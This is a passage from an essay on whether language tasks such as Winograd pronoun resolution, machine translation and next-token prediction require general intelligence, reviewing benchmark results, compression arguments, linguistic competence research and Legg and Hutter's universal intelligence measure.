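A translator often has to work out what a pronoun refers to as well. Kocijan and colleagues give the example "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made." In German, "it" would be *sie* for the shovel (*Schaufel*, feminine) and *er* for the rake (*Rechen*, masculine). To choose *er* correctly, the translator must know that people tend to avoid badly made tools.

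In the 1970s several researchers tried to write such knowledge into programs as rules. According to Kocijan and colleagues, the results were nearly always small demonstrations, and hardly anyone tested them systematically. A much later experiment indicates that the difficulty lay in preparing each sentence and picking out the relevant facts, which nobody had managed to automate. In 2019 Arpit Sharma tested a reasoning program he had designed on 285 sentences similar to Winograd's. When people converted the sentences into a logical form and supplied the background knowledge by hand, the program solved 84.2% of them. When an automatic parser processed the sentences instead, the program solved fewer than half.

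### A test built from pairs

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on Winograd's example, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He thought it would be easier to mark than the Turing test and harder to pass by trickery. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern developed it with him.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ only in a word or two. Each sentence contains two noun phrases and a pronoun, and the words that differ determine which noun phrase the pronoun refers to. People must be able to understand each sentence easily, ideally without noticing that it is ambiguous. In the best-known schema, one sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the other ends in "small" instead. The examiner picks one of the two at random and asks what is too large, or too small.

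Because the sentences come in pairs, a clue that doesn't depend on the special word doesn't help. For example, a program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will choose the suitcase both times, which is wrong for "large" and right for "small". Over many schemas it will score about 50%, the same as guessing.

Two further rules deal with clues in the special word. One excludes pairs such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and its twin with "carcinogenic", because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. The other excludes pairs that a program could solve from how often words occur together. It rules out a pair in which a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast, or so slow, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same texts. Neither trophies nor suitcases have a special connection with being large, so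 the designers expected that a program would need to know that a thing won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small.

It was hard to write natural-sounding sentences that met all these conditions. Davis wrote most of the schemas, at a steady rate of three an hour. The standard collection had 273 sentences and was later extended to 285. In one study that used 143 of them, people answered 92.1% correctly.

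The only contest took place at an AI conference in 2016. The organisers began with 60 pronoun problems from books and other published texts, because these were easier to collect than schemas. In one, from *Little Women*, Mrs March gives a mother tea and gruel "while she dressed the little baby" as tenderly as if it were her own. "She" has to be Mrs March, since nobody would say this of the baby's own mother. The best of the six systems scored 58%. Most of the others used hand-coded knowledge, and their makers had included only what the published examples needed. On new examples they did no better than chance, much as the expert systems of the 1980s failed outside their own subjects.

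### How the challenge fell

Language models did better without a list of facts. The simplest method is to replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compare the probabilities the model gives to each version of the sentence. If "because the trophy is too large" gets a higher probability than "because the suitcase is too large", the answer is the trophy. Researchers then improved the scores by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. The table gives results that Kocijan and colleagues collected.

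| System | Year | Fine-tuned on | Winograd schemas (273) | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small purpose-built language models | 2018 | nothing | 63.7% | – |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | nothing | 70.7% | – |
| BERT (Google) | 2019 | artificial examples and an easier pronoun set | 72.5% | – |
| RoBERTa (Facebook) | 2019 | WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | nothing | 88.3% | 77.7% |
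| T5 (Google) | 2021 | WinoGrande and other common-sense sets | – | 91.3% |
| People | | | 92.1% (on 143 sentences) | 94% |

In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande, a much larger collection. They wanted a test that machines couldn't pass without common sense, because models were already doing well on the original. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote about 44,000 problems, and other workers checked them. Sakaguchi and colleagues then filtered out problems with hidden giveaways. They used RoBERTa to turn each problem into a list of numbers and trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the data. If more than three quarters of the classifiers got a problem right, it became a candidate for removal, since classifiers that simple could only be using surface patterns. After repeated rounds, 12,282 problems remained.

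The filter kept machines' scores low for only about a year. Kocijan and colleagues found that it had missed many flawed problems. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who had terrible nerves. Word association is enough to answer it, because "nerves" goes with "anxiety". The filter had also often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, which left 56% of the problems without the paired sentence that was supposed to cancel out irrelevant clues.

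The original schemas had flaws of this kind too. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word patterns would solve 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker must get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" appears more often with "roof" than with "tree". These items alone can't explain the high scores. A program that got all 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would average 37 + 118 = 155 correct answers, or 57%.

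But models can use subtler patterns than human checkers notice. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that lenient scoring, leftover patterns and leaks from the training data had inflated the results. When they corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. GPT-3 wasn't fine-tuned, so it couldn't have picked up tricks from practice problems, but the schemas had been on the web for years and it may have seen some in training.

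Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped design the test, conclude that it was natural for people and easy to mark but did not adequately measure common sense. They think it was a mistake to assume that machines would need common sense to resolve pronouns just because people use it. Hofstadter had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve the challenge without any understanding.

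Kocijan and colleagues give two main reasons for denying that the successful models had common sense. First, models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for the choice from a list. Second, a fine-tuned model might be able to use a fact for only one purpose. People also use the fact that a large object won't fit into a small container when they pack a suitcase, follow a film or program a robot, but the test doesn't show that a model can do the same. The evidence for continuing failures comes from systems of 2022 and earlier, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it is relevant to the models that beat the test. RoBERTa came within about two percentage points of people on the schemas, and hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent, so the practical claim is false for this test.

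### Translation without rules

Translation went through a similar change in the 1990s, when researchers began to replace hand-written rules with statistics. A statistical system learns from documents that people have translated. It matches each sentence with its translation and estimates how often each word or short phrase corresponds to each possible translation. It also counts which sequences of words are common in the target language. To translate a foreign sentence *f* into English, it looks for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*), where P(*e*) is the probability of *e* and P(*f* | *e*) is the probability that a translator would turn *e* into *f*.

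In a section of his longer 1960 report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel had already criticised what he saw as an overestimation of statistics. His own example shows one difficulty. If "pen" means a writing tool in most of the translated documents, the system will translate it that way unless the nearby words make another meaning more likely. The systems usually counted sequences of only a few words, and few documents contain anything about boxes in playpens.

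Neural translation replaced these systems in the 2010s. A neural system reads the whole sentence and represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It then produces the translation one word at a time. "Pen" therefore has a different representation after "the box was in the" than after "she wrote with a", and information in the training text about where people put things can influence the translation. The system can then choose the right word, but it may still choose the wrong one. In 2021 Denis Emelin and Rico Sennrich tested systems that translate English into German, French and Russian on sentences such as the one about the gardener, and the systems did not resolve the pronouns well.

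Human translators were also still ahead on ordinary text. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems every year. Professional translators marked every error in translations of its 2020 texts, and scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) reports that the best human translation from English to German scored 0.75 and the best machine translation 2.02. From Chinese to English, the scores were 3.43 and 5.03. WMT's earlier, less detailed ratings were unreliable. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that, if anything, they ranked the Chinese-to-English systems in almost the reverse order of the experts' marks.

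### WMT 2025

By 2025 nearly all the systems that teams entered were large language models. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, with human evaluation for 16 language pairs. The organisers collected whole documents instead of single sentences, and mostly chose recent ones so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. For news, social media and speech, they kept the documents that a program estimated would be hardest to translate.

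For 14 of the pairs, bilingual annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. For the other two, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional translators also classified the errors, and the score came from a formula. Annotators rated translations by professional agencies as well as by machines for 15 pairs, nine of which are in the table. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

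| Translation | Human | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
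| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Human translations reached the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs. Differences within that group are too small to be statistically reliable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as the human translators in ten pairs. By this measure, Bar-Hillel's 1962 forecast was wrong, even for material harder than the scientific papers he had in mind.

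Human translators can do better than these scores, though. Kocmi and colleagues note that the agencies' work didn't necessarily get the editing that a published book or a sworn translation gets. Annotators also differed in reliability, and a single person marked all the translations from English to Czech and from Czech to German. A researcher with experience as a translator rechecked 40 of the Serbian documents and found that the annotators had missed obvious errors and marked correct passages as wrong. Gemini still clearly beat the human translation in the recheck, although the human translation had slightly more passages that were unusually idiomatic.

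The results for fiction would probably have surprised Bar-Hillel most. He wrote in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954) that a novel's translator needs imagination, some creative ability, and knowledge of the author's life and society. In 2025, literary texts scored higher than any other type. But the English sample was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers did not select for difficulty. Annotators who look for errors may also give full marks to a translation that is correct but dull.

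Many of the worst failures had little to do with facts about the world. Speech was the hardest material to translate, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. Translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya, were largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. They also tended to produce standard written Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic. A model presumably has the same information about playpens whether it is writing Maasai or Czech, but its training data contains far less Maasai. Other errors were closer to the old problem of common sense. On special test sets, the best systems still had trouble with complex sentences, technical terms and grammatical gender in some languages.

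At least one of the successful systems was a smaller model tuned for translation. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT has 7 billion adjustable values, about a hundredth as many as DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest models in the comparison. It ranked clearly above the human translators in six language pairs, including English to Russian and English to Chinese, but scored only 1.7 in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. Tencent started from a general language model, so the system isn't purely narrow. Still, few people would say that a model of that size has general intelligence, and its success is evidence that human-level translation between well-documented languages requires much less than general intelligence.

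### What the sentences needed

Bar-Hillel was right that the reading of his sentence depends on the sizes of things. If writing pens were as big as rooms, readers would be unsure which pen he meant. A system that regularly gets new sentences of this kind right must therefore contain something that reflects such facts, even if nobody can find them stated there. Kocijan and colleagues are right that resolving pronouns doesn't require common sense, if by common sense they mean the ability to use the same fact for packing, planning and explaining. That doesn't mean a machine needs no information about the world, because the known word patterns account for only a small part of the scores.

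He was wrong about how a machine could acquire the information. He assumed that somebody would have to write down the facts and a scheme for drawing inferences from them, and the record of hand-written rules suggests that this was indeed hopeless. He did not foresee that a program could learn much of what it needed from text people had written for other purposes.

It is harder to judge whether machines now translate sentences like Bar-Hillel's correctly. He left open how common such sentences are, and if they are rare, a system could get every one wrong with little effect on its average score over thousands of ordinary passages. The tests that concentrated on such sentences, like Emelin and Sennrich's, predate the current language models. But Bar-Hillel's standard was the quality of a qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and machines can now meet that standard for several pairs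 of languages without the general reasoner he thought they would need.

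## What a system learns by predicting text

The systems that now translate well and resolve pronouns learned most of what they needed by predicting text, without anyone having to program in facts such as the size of a playpen. Some researchers argue that predicting text perfectly would require every ability people use when they write, which would make prediction at least as demanding as conversation. The argument works for a perfect predictor, but every real model is imperfect, and an imperfect predictor can score very well while lacking some of those abilities.

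### The argument from perfect prediction

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explains the argument with a detective story. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and the system has to predict the name. A system that knows only which words tend to go together can do little better than divide the probability among the characters. To give the right name a high probability, it would have to use the clues, keeping track of who was where, who had a motive and who lied. Likewise, the next line of a proof depends on the mathematics, and the next remark in a quarrel depends on what the speakers want.

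The quality of a prediction can be measured in bits, or binary digits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined the entropy of a language in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) as the average number of bits that each letter takes in the most efficient possible code. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would take log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits. English takes far fewer because the earlier letters narrow down the next one. Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next character of a text. Different sets of probabilities could lead to the same guesses, so he could only place the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

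Developers score language models in the same way, except that the units are usually tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives probability qᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its cross-entropy loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (log₂ q₁ + log₂ q₂ + … + log₂ q_N)

If the model gave a token a probability of 1/2, that token adds one bit to the sum; if it gave 1/8, the token adds three. Training adjusts the model to reduce L. Over a long enough text, L can't fall below the entropy of the language, and it reaches that minimum only if the model's probabilities match the real ones. A perfect predictor is a model that has reached this minimum.

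Prediction is also equivalent to compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, uses a model's predictions to compress text into a file whose length is almost exactly the sum in the formula, so better predictions make a smaller file. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) proposed measuring machine intelligence by how far a program can compress a standard text. He argued that answering "What are roses?" takes the same knowledge as filling the gap in "Roses are ___".

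Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* argues that the Turing test reduces to predicting text. Suppose a machine can compute the probability P(s) of any string of text s. Let q be a conversation that ends in a question, and let a be a possible answer. The probability that a person would give that answer is P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q), where qa is the conversation followed by the answer. A machine that picks its answers with these probabilities will answer just as people do, including their mistakes, so no judge can tell it from a person. If the Turing test is AI-complete, as Yampolskiy argued, then perfect text prediction is AI-hard.

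Perfect prediction is harder than the Turing test, because a machine can pass the test without matching the probabilities of people's answers. Suppose people answer "What are roses?" with "flowers" 60% of the time and "red" 40% of the time, and the judge expects these proportions. A machine that always says "flowers" gives the judge −log₂ 0.6 = 0.74 bits of surprise per answer. A real person gives 0.97 bits on average, because the less likely answer sometimes comes up. By this measure the machine seems more human than the person, which may partly explain why judges preferred GPT-4.5 to real people. A compression program that always predicted "flowers" would do badly whenever the answer was "red".

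One objection is that people are intelligent but can't compress text. Mahoney replies that compression has two parts. The hard part is knowing that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod", which people do easily. The other part is assigning codes to the strings and recovering the exact text from the codes, which is easy for a computer but practically impossible for a person.

The best compression program Mahoney tested in 1999 needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, well above the range for people. He also scrambled a Thomas Hardy novel by reversibly swapping letters, words or phrases, and concluded that the better programs made more use of grammar and meaning. This fits his theory, although none of the programs came close to compressing text so well that they would have needed to work out who committed a murder in a story.

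In one respect, perfect prediction would require more than the abilities used to write the text. A novelist knows who the murderer is before writing the last page, and a scientist who reports a measurement has already seen it, but a predictor has only the preceding text. It has to work out what the writer already knew whenever that text contains enough information to do so. Otherwise, even a perfect predictor can only assign probabilities to the possible continuations.

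### How little the average depends on reasoning

Real models aren't perfect, and the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are much easier to predict than the murderer's name. Suppose that one token in 1,000 requires reasoning, and that a model learns to reason well enough to raise the probability it gives the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss on that token falls by log₂ (0.9 / 0.1) = 3.17 bits. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the loss falls by about 0.003 bits per token.

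This improvement is tiny compared with the loss of a real model. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured a perplexity of 12.5 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion adjustable values. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits per token, so GPT-J's loss is about 3.6 bits per token, more than a thousand times the improvement from reasoning. A model could achieve the same improvement without reasoning by raising the probability it gives to each of the other correct tokens by about 0.2 per cent, for example from 0.500 to 0.501.

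Nobody could tell from the average, either, that a model was so close to perfect that it must be able to reason. Shannon's two bounds on the entropy of English are 0.7 bits per character apart. A token is roughly four characters long, so the uncertainty per token is nearly 900 times the improvement in the example. The story also contains many tokens that are easier to predict. Once the detective has named the murderer, the name will probably appear again on the same page, and a model can predict it there by copying.

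However, a model can learn something that hardly affects its average loss. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, describe research on phrases such as "Surprising though I know it may be", which adds a clause to the usual "Surprising though it may be". A collection of 7 billion sentences contained only 58 examples, yet models had some ability to recognise the phrase as grammatical, presumably because they had learned from more common patterns. A model might learn to reason in the same way, if what it learns from ordinary sentences also helps with the rare difficult ones. The calculation shows that a low loss doesn't prove that a model can reason, so researchers have to test reasoning directly.

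### People against models at guessing the next token

Shlegeris and colleagues compared how well people and models predict text. They paid 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web, and showed them the right answer after each guess. The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, a model from 2020, got 56% right on the same material. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, beat every player. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't help much.

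Since models are trained to give probabilities rather than single guesses, a second game compared people's probabilities with the models'. The players saw two possible next tokens and said how likely each was to be the real one. People did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million adjustable values. This result is less certain because some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence. In the first game, the gap also narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. But only a large error would reverse the result for the bigger models.

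People still wrote more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to estimate the probability of every possible one. Prediction also rewards knowledge of details that don't matter for coherence, such as how common a surname is. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly argues that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, yet plan poorly. This suggests that a person could predict text much less accurately than a model and still solve a murder mystery that the model can't.

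This is a problem for using prediction to measure intelligence. On his web page *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, Mahoney said that Shannon's range suggested the AI problem was "close to being solved", with perhaps 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text. His later *Rationale* says, more carefully, that a program that compressed its test file as well as people can predict it would have solved language modelling, but that nobody knew whether the benchmark would lead to AI. The more careful view was right, since models that can barely hold a conversation have since beaten people at prediction.

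### Formal and functional competence

If prediction doesn't guarantee every ability, we need to know which ones it does teach. Mahowald and colleagues divide the ability to use a language into two parts. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the language's rules and patterns. English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" couldn't. They also know to say "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet *are* on the table", even though the noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which relies on abilities that aren't specific to language, such as reasoning, knowing facts, keeping track of a changing situation, and understanding other people. For example, the meaning of "Water!" depends on whether a thirsty traveller gasps it or an impatient diner calls it out to a waiter.

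They think people confuse the two kinds of competence because the two nearly always appear together. People then wrongly assume that anything that writes well must think well, or that a system that reasons badly can't have learned the language.

The distinction also exposes a weakness in Shapiro's argument that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. If "complete" includes functional competence, he is right almost by definition, because that includes whatever reasoning and knowledge a conversation may require. If it means only formal competence, his conclusion doesn't follow, because a system might know the language and little else.

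### Evidence that the two separate in people

In people, the clearest evidence that language is separate from other kinds of thinking comes from global aphasia, a severe loss of the ability to speak and understand language, usually after a stroke. Some patients keep only a handful of words. Mahowald and colleagues report that such patients can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. If these abilities depended on the brain's language system, the patients should have lost them too.

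Aphasia shows that thought can survive without much language, but the reverse case, language without much thought, is more relevant to machines. People with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys general knowledge, can still speak, but they may not know that pumpkins are usually orange. They also fail tests that use pictures, so their problem isn't just with finding words. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli described a more striking case in *The Mind of a Savant* (1995). Christopher, a British man, scored far below average on non-verbal intelligence tests and couldn't look after himself, but he knew more than fifteen languages to some degree. He is only one person, though, and even someone who needs daily care has many abilities that no chess program has.

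Brain imaging supports the division. Researchers find the areas that are active while a person reads or listens to sentences, then check whether the same areas respond to anything else. Mahowald and colleagues report that the language areas respond to speech, reading and sentence production, but not to arithmetic, logic, computer code or music. Reasoning problems activate a different set of areas, even when people read the problems in words. Patients with more damage to those areas tend to do worse on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems. The language areas don't even seem to follow a story from one sentence to the next. A third set of areas probably does that.

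This is good evidence that adults process grammar and reasoning separately, but weaker evidence that anyone could learn one without the other. Children who get access to a language late also develop social reasoning late, and adults who know words for particular numbers are better at thinking about exact quantities. The brain results also don't show how a machine must work. Mahowald and colleagues suspect that a model would need separate parts for the two kinds of competence, but accept that a differently organised system could in principle behave the same way.

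### How well models know the rules

Models learned grammar before they learned to do much else. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that GPT-2, in 2019, already wrote largely grammatical English, even when it made little sense. On BLiMP, a test of how often a model prefers a correct sentence to one with a small grammatical error, one model scored 86% after training on roughly as much language as a child hears. People scored 89%. Tests with nonsense sentences suggest that models learn more than which words go together. Given "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair", models still tend to choose "sleep" over "sleeps".

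Some apparent failures came from the way researchers ran the tests. Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes two studies of sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that GPT-2 and similar models did worse than chance on the inner verb, "holds", although people generally do better. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that the people had received instructions and the models hadn't. When he gave Chinchilla two example sentences first, the smaller version of the model did at least as well as people, and the larger version did better than them on almost every type of sentence.

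The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan thinks such results should end the argument. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), he rejects the complaint that models can't draw the diagrams linguists use to show sentence structure. His five-year-old can't draw them either, but is a highly competent user of language. "What counts is use!", he writes. He cites an earlier study in which he and his colleagues found ChatGPT-4 better than people at judging whether sentences are grammatical. In a newer, informal experiment, GPT-5 and human volunteers had to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible. Raters found GPT-5's sentences about as meaningless as the volunteers' and could not reliably tell which were which.

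Lupyan is right that a speaker doesn't need a theory of grammar. But he also says that language is for doing things, such as working out what people are thinking, collaborating with them and persuading them. By that standard, writing meaningless sentences isn't the most useful test. His evidence about wider use is mainly that models pass the Turing test and that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test experiments, judges mostly made small talk. The number of users shows that people find the system useful, but not which of the things people do with language it can do.

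Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, defends language models using the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of a language as everything that people say and write in it. On this view, rules are very frequent patterns, and a model that matches the frequencies has modelled the language. Borchmann adds that using a word such as "justice" correctly only requires knowing how it relates to other words, and that it doesn't matter whether this counts as human understanding. This is a reasonable way to define the subject of linguistics, but it equates mastery of language with mastery of text, and a machine with that mastery might still be unable to do what the text describes.

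### Where models still differ from people

When people talk, they often leave part of their meaning unsaid. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with two kinds of "if" sentence. In one, Mary says Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and he doesn't mow it. Most people conclude that he didn't get the money. In the other, Mary says there is pizza in the oven if John is hungry, and he isn't. People often conclude that the pizza is there anyway, since his appetite can't affect it. In strict logic neither conclusion follows, because Mary has only said what is true if Paul mows the lawn or John is hungry.

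Morosi and colleagues gave such questions to 313 people and, in late 2025, to 25 models, in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. People drew the expected conclusion about the money more than 88% of the time and the expected conclusion about the pizza 57% of the time. People and models did about equally well on simpler questions, where the text stated the facts, but the models did much worse on questions that depended on an unstated meaning. Twelve of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to strict logic. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if", so they were usually right about the money and wrong about the pizza. Llama 3.3, for instance, scored 97% on questions like the one about the money and 17% on questions like the one about the pizza.

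Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle literal meaning well but can't yet use context as people do. This may be too harsh on the first group of models. The questions asked what was true "based on what Mary says", which sounds like a logic exam, and the scoring gave no credit for the strictly logical answer. People missed the expected answer about the pizza more than 40% of the time. The second group, which didn't include the strongest models, is harder to defend, because neither logic nor ordinary conversation suggests that the pizza has gone.

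Human and model writing also differ in longer texts. Lappin reports a 2026 study by Nikolai Ilinykh and colleagues, who compared 60 human stories about sequences of film images with stories by five models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o. They combined five measures of coherence, such as whether characters stay in the story, into a single score. People scored 0.50 and the best models 0.45. With more detailed instructions, the scores were 0.48 and 0.46. These differences are small, and the researchers devised the scale themselves. The models also did better than people on one of the five measures, how closely the characters matched the pictures.

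The human stories were also much harder to predict. Qwen3-VL, one of the five models, had a perplexity of 13.6 on the human stories and between 3.1 and 4.3 on the other models' stories. The models seem to behave like the machine that always says that roses are flowers, choosing likely continuations more often than people do. This is good enough to sound fluent and may even help in a Turing test, but it gives their writing different probabilities from human writing, and Mahoney's argument requires the probabilities to be the same.

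The evidence for gaps in reasoning is older. Lappin argues that models depend on sophisticated pattern recognition and often fail when a problem differs from those in their training. One of his examples is a 2025 study in which Alex Duchnowski and colleagues rewrote textbook puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a set of places, as everyday situations. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 fell quickly as the number of items grew, and a simple rule that always takes the best next step matched or beat most versions of the models. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show that people would do better. Lappin's other main examples include BERT and Llama-2, which are older still. These results support a claim about what models of that period had learned, but they don't show what the models of 2026 can do.

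*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of an August 2025 workshop on neuroscience and AI, gives a similarly mixed assessment. It describes models as equal or superior to people on many language tasks, but notes that small changes that wouldn't trouble a person can still disrupt the models' performance on other tasks. This assessment is the judgement of specialists, not the result of a new experiment.

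### What further training adds

Text prediction alone doesn't teach a model to answer questions. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, explains that GPT-3 had not learned that an answer should follow a question. It might rephrase the question instead, which is also a possible continuation of a text. OpenAI's researchers therefore collected tens of thousands of instructions with suitable answers. They also trained a second model to predict how people would rate a reply, and used its ratings as rewards. The result was GPT-3.5, which led to ChatGPT.

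Some of this training seems to bring out knowledge that a model already has. In preliminary tests, Lupyan found that models trained only on prediction had trouble writing a truly meaningless sentence. They learned to do it after further training on a small set of instructions and answers unrelated to judging grammar. The models must already have known the rules of the language, since such a small set could hardly have taught those rules.

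Training on problem solving changes what the model is rewarded for. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. In the earlier calculation, raising the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9 improved the average loss by only 0.003 bits. If that token is the answer to a problem, the same change raises the share of problems solved from one in ten to nine in ten, and that share is all this kind of training measures.

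Writing out the steps also helps a model learn. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites work arguing that a model can learn some problems with many steps only if the training text shows each step. Much human writing leaves steps out. A detective story, for example, gives the culprit's name and perhaps a page of explanation, but not the detective's wrong turns.

The failures that Mahowald and colleagues found in GPT-3 and GPT-4, such as mistakes in multiplying large numbers, are a poor guide to later models. They also observed, more generally, that models learned grammar from prediction alone but often needed further training or outside tools, such as a calculator, for reasoning and other functional abilities. That observation has held up better, and it means that a later model's success at mathematics doesn't show that learning a language was enough to produce it.

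Rewards of this kind work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and computer programming. It is much harder to check automatically whether a listener has understood what a speaker left unsaid. In the experiment with the lawn and the pizza, models trained for reasoning scored 64.8% over all the questions and ordinary models scored 63.8%, which is not a reliable difference. Morosi and colleagues warn that their selection of models wasn't balanced enough to establish cause and effect, but the result provides no evidence that practice at solving problems also taught the models to interpret what people say.

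Learning from rewards also depends on the earlier training. The program can reward a model only when it solves a problem, so the model has to solve some problems before it can learn to solve them regularly. Training on text makes this possible by teaching the model the language of the problem and many of the facts and methods it needs. Bostrom expected that a machine with a full human understanding of language would need little or no further work to become generally intelligent. Models that had mastered only the formal part of a language still needed a different kind of training, with different goals, before they could reliably use what they had learned.

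## Why a varied environment might demand general ability

Descartes thought that nobody could build a machine with enough special parts for all the events of life. The argument that open-ended environments are AI-complete is similar. If designers can't list in advance what will happen, they can't give a machine a special skill for each event, so the machine needs a general one. Since 2007, several researchers have tried to express this idea mathematically.

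### Success across many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turn the phrase into a formula. They assume that the environment also sends the agent a reward, a number that shows how well it is doing, and that the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's score is then

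Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

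A narrow machine such as Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure, because chess is only one term in the sum and in nearly all the others it would do no better than by acting at random.

The main reply came from Jan Leike and Hutter himself, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which the definition doesn't specify. Leike and Hutter proved that the best possible agent under one language can get almost the lowest possible score under another. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*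 (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects that justification. The formula is also hard to use as a test, because a computer can only approach the true value without ever being sure of reaching it, as Legg and Veness point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

A better set of weights might reduce these problems with the measure. The claim about open-ended environments faces a more basic problem. Legg and Hutter get breadth by adding up scores across many environments, so their definition doesn't show that any one environment, however varied, demands breadth from the agents in it.

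### One goal in a rich environment

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, knowledge and learning, all serve to maximise reward. If so, an agent with one simple goal would develop all of them in a single environment, provided that environment was rich enough. Course slides from McGill University, where one of the four authors teaches, describe the paper as a thought experiment and give the example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. The robot would have to tell dirty plates from clean ones and remember where things go. It would do better if it could also follow a conversation about dinner guests, or persuade the children to make less mess.

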